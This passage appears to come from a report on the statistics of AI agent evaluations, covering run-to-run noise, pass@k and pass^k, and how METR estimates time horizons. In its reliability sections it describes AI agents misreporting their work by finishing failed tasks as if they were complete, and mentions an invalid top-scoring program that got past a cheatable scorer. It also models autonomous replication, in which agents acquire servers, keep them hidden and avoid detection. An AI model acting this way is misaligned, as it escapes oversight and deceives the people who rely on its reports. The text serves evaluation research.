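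Noise also affects the choice of scaffold. Two of the methods that Zeng and colleagues tested appeared to improve their agents by 7 to 9 points on the scores the methods used to select changes. When the researchers retested the same versions, the change was between a gain of 0.4 points and a loss of 3.2. An evaluator who tries several scaffolds on a small development set and keeps the highest scorer could make the same mistake. The chosen scaffold may be no better than the rest, and the final test would then understate what the model can do.

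In the flight-delay experiment, when two agents were compared by their averages over three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the best scaffold from the worst on the same model would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Switching to a larger model had a clearer effect, of about 0.009, but the smaller model still came out ahead 28% of the time when each was run once.

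### Memory limits and evaluation software

Some settings shift the score in the same direction on every run. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes testing the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for memory and processing power. These ranged from no limit to exact enforcement of the suite's recommended amounts, which shut down any task environment that exceeded them even for a moment.

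Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strictest setting to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% without a limit. The success rate did not change significantly up to the threefold level, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4, to 6 points above the strictest setting. The extra memory let agents use approaches that had been impossible before. In one task that requires fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing several large software packages. Under a tight limit, this uses up the memory before they have written any code. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory.

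Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where raising memory to five times the baseline added 1.5 points across 227 problems with ten runs each. It advises readers to distrust leads of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their settings. Its staff also noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, but did not measure this.

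Like a poor scaffold, a tight memory limit makes the agent look weaker on every run, which raises the risk of a false negative. The right limit depends on the danger being tested for, because an agent automating research inside an AI company would probably have plenty of memory, while one trying to keep itself running on stolen or rented computers might not.

METR tested the effect of evaluation software when it replaced Vivaria, a system it built in 2023, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran five models on its older suite of 170 tasks in both systems. These are the 50% time horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

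| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2 to 18.1) | 6.0 (2.8 to 12.4) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29 to 94) | 59 (27 to 114) |
| o3 | 94 (49 to 171) | 78 (39 to 150) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56 to 247) | 164 (71 to 437) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104 to 1,285) | 270 (106 to 1,258) |

In METR's task-by-task comparison, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria than in Inspect, while the other three models showed no significant difference. If the five comparisons were independent, chance would produce two or more significant results only about 2% of the time. METR suspects that Vivaria's scaffold, including its prompts, suited these two models slightly better. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was a third longer in Inspect, but its success rates did not differ significantly. A stronger model's horizon depends heavily on the few longest tasks, so a handful of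 changed results can alter it substantially.

METR also compared the two systems task by task. Averaged across the models, scores were higher in Vivaria on 51 tasks and in Inspect on 31, but only three of the differences were significant and METR saw no pattern in the outliers. It then ran three of the models on its newer suite in both systems. o3's horizon was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect, so its earlier advantage either depended on the old tasks or was partly luck. METR concluded that the change of software explained relatively little of the difference between its old and new estimates.

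### From short tasks to autonomy tests

Most of the tasks in these experiments, apart from METR's, are short and have little to do with autonomy. They include answering questions from documents, editing spreadsheets and finding objects in a text-based household game. Fixing software is closer to AI research, and the flight-delay task is a small piece of machine-learning work, but none of the repeated-run studies tested agents on tasks that take a person several days.

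Bjarnason and colleagues expect results to vary more on longer tasks, because small differences have more time to build up. They infer this from how soon runs diverge and did not compare short tasks with long ones. A longer run also gives an agent more chances to notice and fix a mistake, which would reduce the variation. Their scaffolds kept the full history of each run in the agent's context, whereas agents on long tasks often have to summarise earlier work, and a summary may leave out different things each time.

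On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the one-third agent, which imitates GPT-5's results on them, has a run-to-run variance of 0.083. On SWE-bench Verified, the variance is about 0.06 for Devstral-2 in nano-agent and 0.11 for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym. This is some evidence that run-to-run variance on METR's medium-length tasks is in the same range as on ordinary software fixes, though it could be quite different on METR's 31 longest tasks.

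Repeating a fixed suite also doesn't show how results would change on other tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured one such change by testing their agents' programs on flights from the following year. The programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code, and the rankings of programs from the same agent correlated only weakly between the two years (0.38). The original 52 repeats could not have shown this because they all used flights from the same year.

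The SWE-bench results have the same limitation. Averaging over ten repeats reduces the run-to-run error in DeepSWE-preview's R2E-Gym score to about 0.5 points. If the 500 tasks are a random sample of similar software problems, the choice of tasks adds a standard error of about 1.5 points. With only 31 tasks, it would add 6 points.

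## Succeeding once, on average or every time

When an agent solves a task in three of six runs, evaluators can count the task as solved, half solved or unsolved, and each choice has a corresponding measure. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, pass@1 is the probability that a single run succeeds (the ordinary success rate), and pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed. If p is the agent's true success rate on a task and its runs are independent, these measures are the averages over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k, p and p^k, respectively.

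For some agents, the rate of succeeding at least once is 80 percentage points higher than the rate of succeeding every time. If a safety policy sets a required success rate without naming the measure, the choice of measure can therefore often decide how an agent is classified.

### Estimating the measures from a few runs

Evaluators don't know p, only that the agent succeeded c times in m runs. Substituting c/m for p gives a biased estimate of pass^k. For three successes in six runs, it gives a pass^2 of 25%. The unbiased estimate is the chance that two different runs, picked at random from the six, both succeeded. The first is a success with probability 3/6, and the second is then a success with probability 2/5, because two of the remaining five runs succeeded. The product is 20%. The biased estimate is too high because it allows the same successful run to be counted twice.

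In general, with C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a (zero if b is larger than a), the unbiased estimates for one task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts at a task, and pass^k is the probability that it succeeds in all k. Evaluators estimate each from c successes in m runs of a task, then average the estimates over tasks. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave an unbiased formula for pass@k and showed that using c/m as the true success rate consistently underestimates it. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, proposed pass^k, which the same substitution overestimates.

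The formulas work only for k up to m. METR's six runs per task therefore allow estimates up to pass@6, the share of tasks with at least one success, and pass^6, the share with no failures. Estimates for larger k need an assumption about how success rates vary between tasks.

### Repeating one task or attempting several

A suite's average score isn't enough to work out pass@k or pass^k. The one-third agent, which always solves a third of its tasks, never solves another third and solves the rest half the time, has a pass@1 of 50%. Its pass@6 is 1/3 + 1/3 × (1 − 1/64), or 66%, and its pass^6 is 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/64, or 34%. Giving every task a 50% chance of success would produce 98% and 2% instead. Whenever tasks differ in difficulty, using only the average overstates pass@k and understates pass^k.

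When k = 2, pass^2 exceeds the square of pass@1 by the between-task variance, and pass@2 exceeds pass^2 by twice the run-to-run variance.

The coin-flip figures are the right answer to a different question. Pass@k and pass^k describe repeated runs at the same task. If the agent attempts six different tasks drawn at random, its chance of completing all of them really is 0.5⁶. These are the one-third agent's chances in each case:

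| | One success is enough | Every attempt must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Six runs at one task | 66% | 34% |
| One run at each of six tasks | 98% | 2% |

Real dangers include both kinds. An agent looking for computing power could try six unrelated providers, which is closer to the bottom row, or restart the same failed server every week, which is closer to the top.

### One average, two very different agents

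*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents Thinkingbox, a suite of 507 office tasks at five fictional companies. The agent might have to refund part of an order, change a hotel booking or give an employee access to an internal system, while a second language model plays the customer or employee. A run succeeds only if the company's records end up with every required change and no others. A few tasks also have a requirement for the agent's final reply.

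Li and colleagues ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task, for a total of 10,140 runs per model. The table shows six of the models, including Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Model | Average success | At least once in 20 | All 20 times | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% | 334 |
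| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% | 129 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% | 408 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% | 415 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 84.8% | 8.7% | 386 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average success rate, but Astra solves most tasks either every time or never, while Kimi-K3 solves nearly every task some of the time. The published standard errors imply a run-to-run variance of about 0.04 for Astra and 0.13 for Kimi-K3. Among the 18 models, Astra ranks fifth and Kimi-K3 sixth on average success. Kimi-K3 ranks first and Astra eleventh for solving a task at least once, but Astra ranks second and Kimi-K3 seventh for solving it every time.

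The "all 20 times" column gives the unbiased estimate of pass^20, which is the share of tasks each model solved in every run. Li and colleagues mostly report the plug-in estimate, which is higher because it gives partial credit for tasks solved in only some runs. A task solved in 19 of 20 runs adds 0.95²⁰, or 36% of a task, to the plug-in estimate and nothing to the unbiased one. For GPT-5.2, they report 11.75%, but the model solved only 44 of the 507 tasks in all 20 runs, or 8.7%.

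Li and colleagues chose the plug-in estimate because the unbiased one is zero for every task with even a single failure, so it can't separate models on hard tasks. That is a fair reason when ranking models, but the ranking itself depends on which estimate is used. The plug-in estimate puts Kimi-K3 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, 17.6% to 15.5%, but the unbiased one puts Opus 4.6 ahead, because it solved 70 tasks every time and Kimi-K3 solved 68. The published figure for Claude Opus 5, 47.53%, equals 241 out of 507, so that row appears to use the unbiased estimate. An evaluator who wants more resolution could use the unbiased estimate with a smaller k, such as pass^5 from 20 runs.

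### Consistency on other tasks

Large gaps also appear with fewer runs. In *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-step work with real products' tools, Kimi-K3 solved 88% of tasks at least once in three runs and 59% all three times. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) ran coding agents three times on 284 tasks that involve explaining, testing or reorganising code. GPT-5.4 solved 43.5% of tasks on average and 29.2% in all three runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by six percentage points on average, but both solved about 14% in all three runs.

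The repeated runs that Bjarnason and colleagues made on SWE-bench Verified give these figures for k = 5:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

Treating every attempt as an independent coin flip with the same odds would put DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 at 88% and its pass^5 below 1%. The largest gain from extra attempts was 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 with the R2E-Gym scaffold at temperature 0. Its score rose from 35% to about 60%, closing most of the gap to the 64% it reached in a single attempt with the other scaffold.

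Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure consistency separately from ability. They ran 15 models five times on each of 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They excluded another 24 airline tasks in which earlier researchers had found errors. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Averaged over tasks, this equals one minus four times the run-to-run variance, so the two measures contain the same information. With only five runs, the consistency score is biased upwards. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score about 0.2 on average, not 0.

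Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. Over two years of releases, overall reliability (which also covers how well agents cope with rephrased instructions and predict their own failures) improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task, which makes their runs differ more. The measure may also contribute to this pattern, since a weak agent that always fails scores as perfectly consistent.

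The Thinkingbox results partly update this picture. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, both newer than the models in Rabanser and colleagues' study, had mixed results on only 32% and 25% of tasks, compared with 66% for GPT-5.4. But Kimi-K3, also a recent model, had mixed results on 80%, so evaluators can't assume that a more capable model will be more consistent.

### When one success is enough

Pass@k suits dangers in which attempts take few resources and it is easy to tell which one worked. Many copies of an agent might each try to set up a new copy on another computer, and a copy that starts running shows that the attempt worked. A company doing AI research could launch hundreds of runs at a problem that can be scored automatically, such as METR's shuffled-embeddings task, and keep the best program. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing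 at least one success.

Twenty runs would miss an ability this rare 82% of the time, so a few hundred copies of GPT-6 Astra might solve some of the 147 Thinkingbox tasks it never solved. But extra attempts don't help with tasks an agent can never solve. The one-third agent's pass@k never rises above 67%, no matter how large k is.

Failed attempts may also have consequences that the formula ignores. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability d of alerting someone who then stops the whole effort. The chance of eventual success is

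p / (p + d − pd)

If p is 1%, the chance of succeeding before being caught is 50% when d is also 1%, but only 9% when d is 10%. Fraud-prevention teams could therefore make replication much harder than pass@k suggests, even if they catch only one failed attempt in ten. An AI company running its own experiments doesn't face this obstacle.

Retries in a benchmark also start from a clean copy of the task. Thinkingbox, for example, resets the company's records before every run. Li and colleagues analyzed about 80,000 failed runs and found that 43% had left changes nobody asked for. In a real company, the next attempt would start with those changes still in place.

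Picking the best attempt also requires a scorer that agents can't cheat. Otherwise a company could keep an invalid program, like the top-scoring one in the flight-delay experiment.

A single success can be an early warning even when it does no harm by itself. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, so it needs a model that succeeds at least occasionally. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on 187 separate tasks, mostly ones it solved only some of the time. Its average on Thinkingbox rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, above Kimi-K3 and GPT-6 Astra without this training. A developer that dismisses a high pass@k as luck could find that a modest amount of training makes the average much better.

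### When every step has to work

Other dangers depend on a long series of steps. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and one failure ruins the result, an agent completes a 20-step task 36% of the time and a 100-step task 0.6% of the time. For an even chance of completing the 100-step task, it must succeed 99.3% of the time at each step.

If the agent notices its mistakes and can retry each failed step once, its success rate per step rises from 95% to 99.75%, and its chance of completing all 100 steps rises from 0.6% to 78%. Consistency is therefore essential in a long chain only if the agent can't detect or undo its errors.

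Agents often miss their own failures. In 81% of the failed Thinkingbox runs that Li and colleagues analysed, the agent changed the records and then finished normally, as if the task were complete. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error, so the agent had no obvious reason to try again.

Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DMAIC-Bench*, found something similar in data analysis, which is closer to research. Their 97 tasks follow industrial quality control, where each check determines whether the next analysis is valid. For example, an agent should not analyse readings from a measuring instrument it has found to be unreliable. In 174 cases, agents correctly calculated a diagnostic and then ran an analysis that the diagnostic had ruled out. Experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that agents had acted on invalid evidence at 47% of the points where they should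 have stopped or changed course (interval 31% to 61%). An automated researcher that did this could spend months on work based on a false result.

Across the 13 agents, pass@3 ranged from 23% to 37% and pass^3 from 10% to 29%. The failures were partly due to the instructions. When Peng and colleagues told agents that stopping for a good reason counted as completing the task, GPT-6 Astra's correct decisions to stop or change course rose from 23% to 79%, but its correct decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%. A low pass^k under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model could not be reliable under another.

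Rabanser and colleagues argue that the need for reliability grows with autonomy. A coding assistant that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks can still be useful because a person checks its work. An agent acting alone has nobody to catch its failures, and the same would be true of an agent that had escaped human control.

Both of the dangers that evaluators test for include some tasks where an occasional success is enough and others that require consistent success. An agent might need only one success in many attempts to acquire its first server, but it must succeed repeatedly to keep that server paid for, running and hidden. In AI research, a program can quickly score attempts at a faster training algorithm, so an occasional success is valuable. Choices of research direction take longer to evaluate, and errors in them may go unnoticed for months.

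### One model on both sides of a threshold

Suppose a policy called for stronger safeguards once a model succeeded on 50% of tasks like those in Thinkingbox. Kimi-K3 would be above the threshold on pass@20 (95% interval 92% to 96%) and pass@1 (54% to 60%), but far below it on pass^20 (roughly 11% to 17%). None of these intervals includes 50%, so sampling error does not explain the disagreement, and more runs would not remove it.

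The case for pass@k is that an evaluator trying to rule out a danger should look for the most a model can do. Failures may disappear with a better scaffold or further training, and a false negative could lead to serious harm. But pass@k grows with k, and a weak model given enough attempts can pass almost any loosely scored test. On pass@20, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-27B beats Claude Opus 5 by ten points, though Opus 5 succeeds on every attempt at six times as many tasks. A developer that used pass@20 for every test would raise many false alarms.

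Pass^k avoids these alarms and fits METR's expectation that autonomous replication requires much more reliability than a coding test. But it counts every fault in the test against the agent. Li and colleagues score system and connection errors as failures, which is common practice. If such errors occurred at random in 1% of runs, they would lower pass^20 by 18% even for a perfect agent. A developer might then conclude that a model was too unreliable to be dangerous, when the test had caused the failures.

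Pass@1 is the best guide when each success is useful on its own and each failure only wastes time, such as when a company wants to know how much routine research work a model can complete. METR's time horizons are also based on average success. The 80% version requires a higher average, but not repeated success at the same task.

Pass^k can never exceed pass@1, and pass@1 can never exceed pass@k, so evaluators can classify some models without agreeing on the right measure. If a model's pass@k is below the threshold, all three scores are below it, provided that k is at least as large as the number of attempts possible in the dangerous scenario. All three are above the threshold if pass^k is. For models in between, evaluators have to say how many attempts they expect, whether anyone would notice a failure and what its consequences would be.

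Evaluators can calculate all three from the same runs, so reporting them requires no extra runs. None of them reduces the error from having few tasks. With 31 tasks and six runs of each, the one-third agent's pass@6 and pass^6 both have a standard error of about 8.5 points, slightly more than the 7.6 points for its average score.

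## How a time horizon is estimated and why its interval widens

METR's time horizon converts an agent's average success rate into a task length. Agents' success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, so even a fairly small error in the measured rate, such as 10 points either way around 50%, can double or halve the estimated time horizon.

### From human times to a curve

The people METR times are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They start each task with little background, so METR thinks they probably take longer than someone who does similar work every day. METR compares a two-hour task to work that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours.

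A task's estimated length also depends on how evaluators combine several people's times. According to METR, an ordinary average would be about 25% higher than the geometric mean it uses. METR also leaves out failed attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Counting them would raise the estimates further. If every task's length rises by a quarter, every model's time horizon does too, so anyone who sets a threshold in hours also has to specify how evaluators time people.

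METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. The curve is S-shaped, starting near 100% success for very short tasks and ending near zero for very long ones. If t is a task's length, the formula is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the formula gives a one-half chance of success. The slope, b, sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Doubling a task's length divides the odds of success (the chance of success over the chance of failure) by 2^b. This assumes that every doubling adds the same difficulty, whether from one minute to two or from 10 hours to 20. Nguyen and Fithian relax this assumption in their reanalysis.

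The fitting software searches for the h and b that make the model's actual successes and failures most probable. METR's square-root weights make each task from a large family count for less.

At an 80% success rate the odds are 4 to 1, so (t / h)^b must equal 1/4. Solving for t gives the 80% time horizon:

80% horizon = h / 4^(1/b)

For any other success rate q, the horizon is h × ((1 − q)/q)^(1/b). All of these horizons come from the same two numbers, h and b, so METR warns against treating them as separate measurements. A model that improves on very long tasks can have a shorter 80% horizon as a result, because the flatter curve that fits its new successes also predicts more failures on short tasks. METR would prefer a more flexible curve, but it has too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters.

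### A worked example with Claude Opus 4.6

METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, and its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. The first is 10.3 times the second, so the slope b is ln 4 / ln 10.3, or about 0.6. Doubling a task's length therefore lowers the odds of success by only about a third.

The table shows the success rates that the curve predicts for a 12-hour horizon. It also shows the rates that a curve with the same slope would predict if the true horizon were 5.3 or 66 hours, the ends of the 95% interval.

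| Task length | Horizon of 5.3 hours | Horizon of 12 hours | Horizon of 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 73% | 81% | 92% |
| 8 hours | 44% | 56% | 78% |
| 20 hours | 31% | 42% | 67% |
| 40 hours | 23% | 33% | 57% |

For a model with a 12-hour horizon, predicted success falls only from 56% on eight-hour tasks to 33% on 40-hour tasks, so a small error in the success rate produces a large error in the horizon. If Opus 4.6 really succeeded on 60% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, its odds of success would be 1.5 times as high and its horizon would be about twice as long (1.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 2). At 40%, the horizon would be about half as long.

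The original March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a steeper curve, with a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes and an 80% horizon of 37 seconds, which gives a slope of about 0.8. The same 10-point error would have changed its horizon by a factor of 1.7.

The sampling theory for average scores roughly predicts how wide the interval for Opus 4.6 should be. With 31 tasks and six runs of each, the one-third agent's score has a standard error of 7.6 points, so its 95% interval extends 15 points either way. If METR had only its 31 longest tasks and already knew the slope, an error of 15 points would change the horizon by a factor of 2.8, giving an interval of about 4 to 34 hours. METR's actual interval starts a little above 4 hours because the suite's shorter tasks also provide some information. Its upper end is almost twice 34 hours, largely because METR also has to estimate the slope.

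### Resampling families, tasks and runs

METR calculates its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples the data at three levels:

1. Draw task families at random from the roughly 80 in the suite until there are as many as before. Each draw is from the full list, so some families appear several times and others not at all.
2. Draw tasks in the same way within each chosen family.
3. Draw runs in the same way within each chosen task.
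4. Fit the curve to the resampled data and record the time horizon.

The software repeats this process many times, then discards the lowest and highest 2.5% of the recorded horizons. The remaining range is the 95% interval. METR's full analysis needs around 300,000 curve fits, mostly to calculate these intervals.

The bootstrap is slightly noisy. METR has published three intervals around the same estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on its older suite, with upper ends of 1,225, 1,268 and 1,285 minutes. The random draws probably explain the differences, which are small compared with the width of the interval.

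Resampling at every level also counts some of the variance twice. The differences between tasks' observed scores already include some luck from the runs, and resampling the runs adds that luck again. For the one-third agent's average score, with six runs per task, this makes the interval only about 3% too wide. Resampling tasks within families has a similar effect, which would be about 8% for families of three tasks whose success rates have a correlation of 0.5. METR's intervals may therefore be slightly too wide as a measure of sampling error.

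The intervals around METR's time horizon estimates are much too wide as a measure of run-to-run variance. When METR moved to new evaluation software, every re-estimated horizon fell inside the old interval. But METR cautions that those intervals account for how the estimate could change with a new set of tasks, so they would hide a real difference between two systems running the same tasks.

The bootstrap leaves out other sources of error. It treats each task's human time as exact, for example. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including uncertainty in those times widens the intervals by 14%. The bootstrap can also resample only the kinds of task that METR wrote. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, partly because the models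 perceived the screen poorly. An agent that had to rent servers by clicking through ordinary web pages might therefore be far less capable than its software horizon suggests.

### Why the upper end moves further

METR's intervals are roughly even for models in the middle of the suite's range and lopsided for models near the top. The last two columns of this table show how many times smaller the interval's lower end is than the estimate, and how many times larger its upper end is. All horizons are in minutes.

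| Model and suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Factor below | Factor above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023), 228 tasks | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| o3, 228 tasks | 121 | 74 to 201 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5, 228 tasks | 214 | 117 to 480 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 170 tasks | 289 | 110 to 1,268 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 228 tasks | 320 | 170 to 729 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 228 tasks | about 720 | 318 to 3,960 | 2.3 | 5.5 |

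A suite with only two lengths of task shows why. Suppose an agent solves 81% of one-hour tasks, and the evaluators know this rate exactly. They are less sure of its success rate on 20-hour tasks, the longest they have. Two points are enough to determine the logistic curve, so each possible rate on the 20-hour tasks gives a different slope and horizon:

| Success on 20-hour tasks | Slope | 50% time horizon |
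|---|---|---|
| 27% | 0.82 | 6 hours |
| 42% | 0.59 | 12 hours |
| 57% | 0.39 | 41 hours |
| 72% | 0.17 | about 5,400 hours |

Equal changes in the success rate produce unequal changes in the horizon. Starting from 42%, losing 15 points halves the horizon, while gaining 15 points makes it three and a half times as long. Gaining another 15 points produces a meaningless horizon of more than two working years. Extra successes on the longest tasks raise the far end of the curve and flatten it, so it reaches 50% at a much longer task length. Extra failures make the curve steeper, which keeps the 50% point close to the lengths of the tasks the evaluators have.

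To put an upper limit on a model's time horizon, a suite needs tasks that the model mostly fails. METR's suite had few of these for Opus 4.6. Its hardest tasks take people about 30 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). In one, the agent must fix a four-wheeled robot's control program so that the robot can follow curved paths quickly even when its wheels slip. The curve for Opus 4.6 predicts a 37% success rate on 30-hour tasks. Predicted success doesn't fall to 20% until tasks take about 120 hours, four times as long as the suite's longest tasks.

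The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five. If METR resampled these 19 tasks independently, about one resample in 11 would contain two or fewer unsolved tasks. With so few failures, the fitted curve would be flatter and the horizon much longer. METR instead resamples whole families of tasks, which makes the number of unsolved tasks vary even more.

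Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the horizon of Opus 4.6 to about eight or 20 hours, compared with METR's first estimate of 14 and a half hours. METR made that estimate before correcting a mistake in its curve fitting. Changing one of 31 equally weighted tasks from a failure to a success raises the average success rate by about three percentage points, which would lengthen a 12-hour horizon by only a quarter if the slope stayed the same. The real effect is probably larger because a change at the far end of the curve also alters the slope, and because a task with no others in its family has extra weight.

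The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain, because METR estimated most of them instead of timing people doing them. If these estimates were all too high or all too low, the far end of the curve would be in the wrong place, and resampling would not reveal the error.

### Longer tasks and stronger models

Adding long tasks narrows the interval. METR's enlarged suite of January 2026 has 31 tasks lasting at least eight hours, up from 14. For Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio of the interval's upper end to the estimate fell from 4.4 to 2.3, and the ratio of the estimate to the lower end fell from 2.6 to 1.9. If only the long tasks mattered and the error shrank with the square root of their number, these ratios would have fallen to 2.7 and 1.9. The lower side of the interval narrowed about as much as this predicts, and the upper side narrowed more, perhaps because the model failed some of the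 new tasks.

METR had already doubted the old upper end of about 20 hours. Its staff thought the figure reflected the shortage of long tasks and would have been surprised if Opus 4.5 were that capable. The new upper end of about 12 hours supports their judgment. It also shows that people who have worked with a model may know more about its abilities than the interval indicates.

The improvement didn't last. METR announced the enlarged suite on January 29, 2026, and published a horizon for Opus 4.6 on February 20. After the later correction, the interval for Opus 4.6 was wider relative to its estimate than that for Opus 4.5 had been on the old suite. The enlarged suite had twice as many long tasks, but the best model's horizon had also doubled.

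The curve is also why METR's warning with Claude Mythos Preview applied from 16 hours, even though the hardest tasks take 30 hours. A model with a 16-hour horizon and the same slope as Opus 4.6 would still solve about 41% of 30-hour tasks, so the suite would have no tasks long enough for the model to fail much more often than it succeeded.

Models may soon be able to complete even the longer tasks in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. Faisal, again citing The Information, reports that the length of tasks the leading models can complete was still doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a suite has to include tasks about ten times as long each year to stay equally far beyond what the models can complete.

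Timing people on such tasks is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and four attempts at each of 31 such tasks would cost about $1 million. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to leave their jobs for several weeks. Even these tasks might be too short. If a model has a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, its predicted success rate does not fall to 20% until tasks take about 410 hours, or ten working weeks.

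Very long tasks may also measure something different from shorter ones. METR requires each task to be a single piece of work that is hard to split up, so solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Cotra points out that debugging one failing test is hard to divide between people, but a project lasting months usually divides into parts that different people can do at once. If this were true of all large projects, agents that could consistently finish 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on projects of any size, and an evaluator would learn little more from a longer horizon. Cotra doubts that it is entirely true, because dividing up a six-month project so precisely might itself take two months.

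METR's more open-ended tasks avoid some of these problems but introduce others. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing AI evaluations, whereas models were "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These ratings are useful evidence about automated research, which requires this kind of judgment. But they don't convert directly into hours, and they depend on who gives them as well as on the choice of tasks. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

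### Comparing two models

Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 attempted the same tasks, so much of the error cancels in the ratio of their horizons, as it does in the difference between two scores. The overlap between METR's intervals for the two models therefore doesn't mean they might be equally capable. An evaluator can measure the error that remains in the ratio by calculating both horizons and their ratio from every bootstrap resample.

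How much cancels depends on the correlation between the models' errors. Suppose the 95% interval for each model extends a factor of two above and below its estimate, with the errors measured on a logarithmic scale:

| Correlation between the errors | Factor of uncertainty in the ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.55 |

The ratio of two models' horizons is more certain than either horizon only if the correlation between the errors in their estimates is above 0.5. METR describes the error bars for comparisons as "a bit smaller" than those for single models, which suggests a correlation somewhat above 0.5. METR sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% better than the previous best.

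Saturation also makes models harder to compare. A task that both models always solve provides no information about which is better, and stronger models differ on fewer tasks. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about twice that for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether progress had accelerated or the jump was a statistical accident.

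The errors cancel much less when the models were tested on different suites. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% when METR enlarged its suite, while the estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The two suites shared 155 tasks, although METR had revised 53 of them. METR thinks the new tasks had a slightly different mix of difficulty, which means the two suites measure slightly different things. An evaluator shouldn't treat the ratio of a new model's horizon on one suite to an old model's horizon on another as a measure of progress.

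Long-term trends are more precise than estimates for single models because they combine many models over a wide range. On the enlarged suite, METR estimates that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, with an interval from 107 to 161 days, or a factor of about 1.2 in either direction. Between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to 320 minutes, which is about six and a half doublings. A twofold error in one model's horizon equals only one of those doublings, and the other models further reduce its effect on the trend.

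The interval assumes that the trend was steady over the chosen period. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives an early example of how much this assumption can matter. The results did not depend much on the choice of tasks or models, but fitting the trend to data from 2024 and 2025 alone made the projected date at which AI would complete month-long tasks half the time about two and a half years earlier.

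### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

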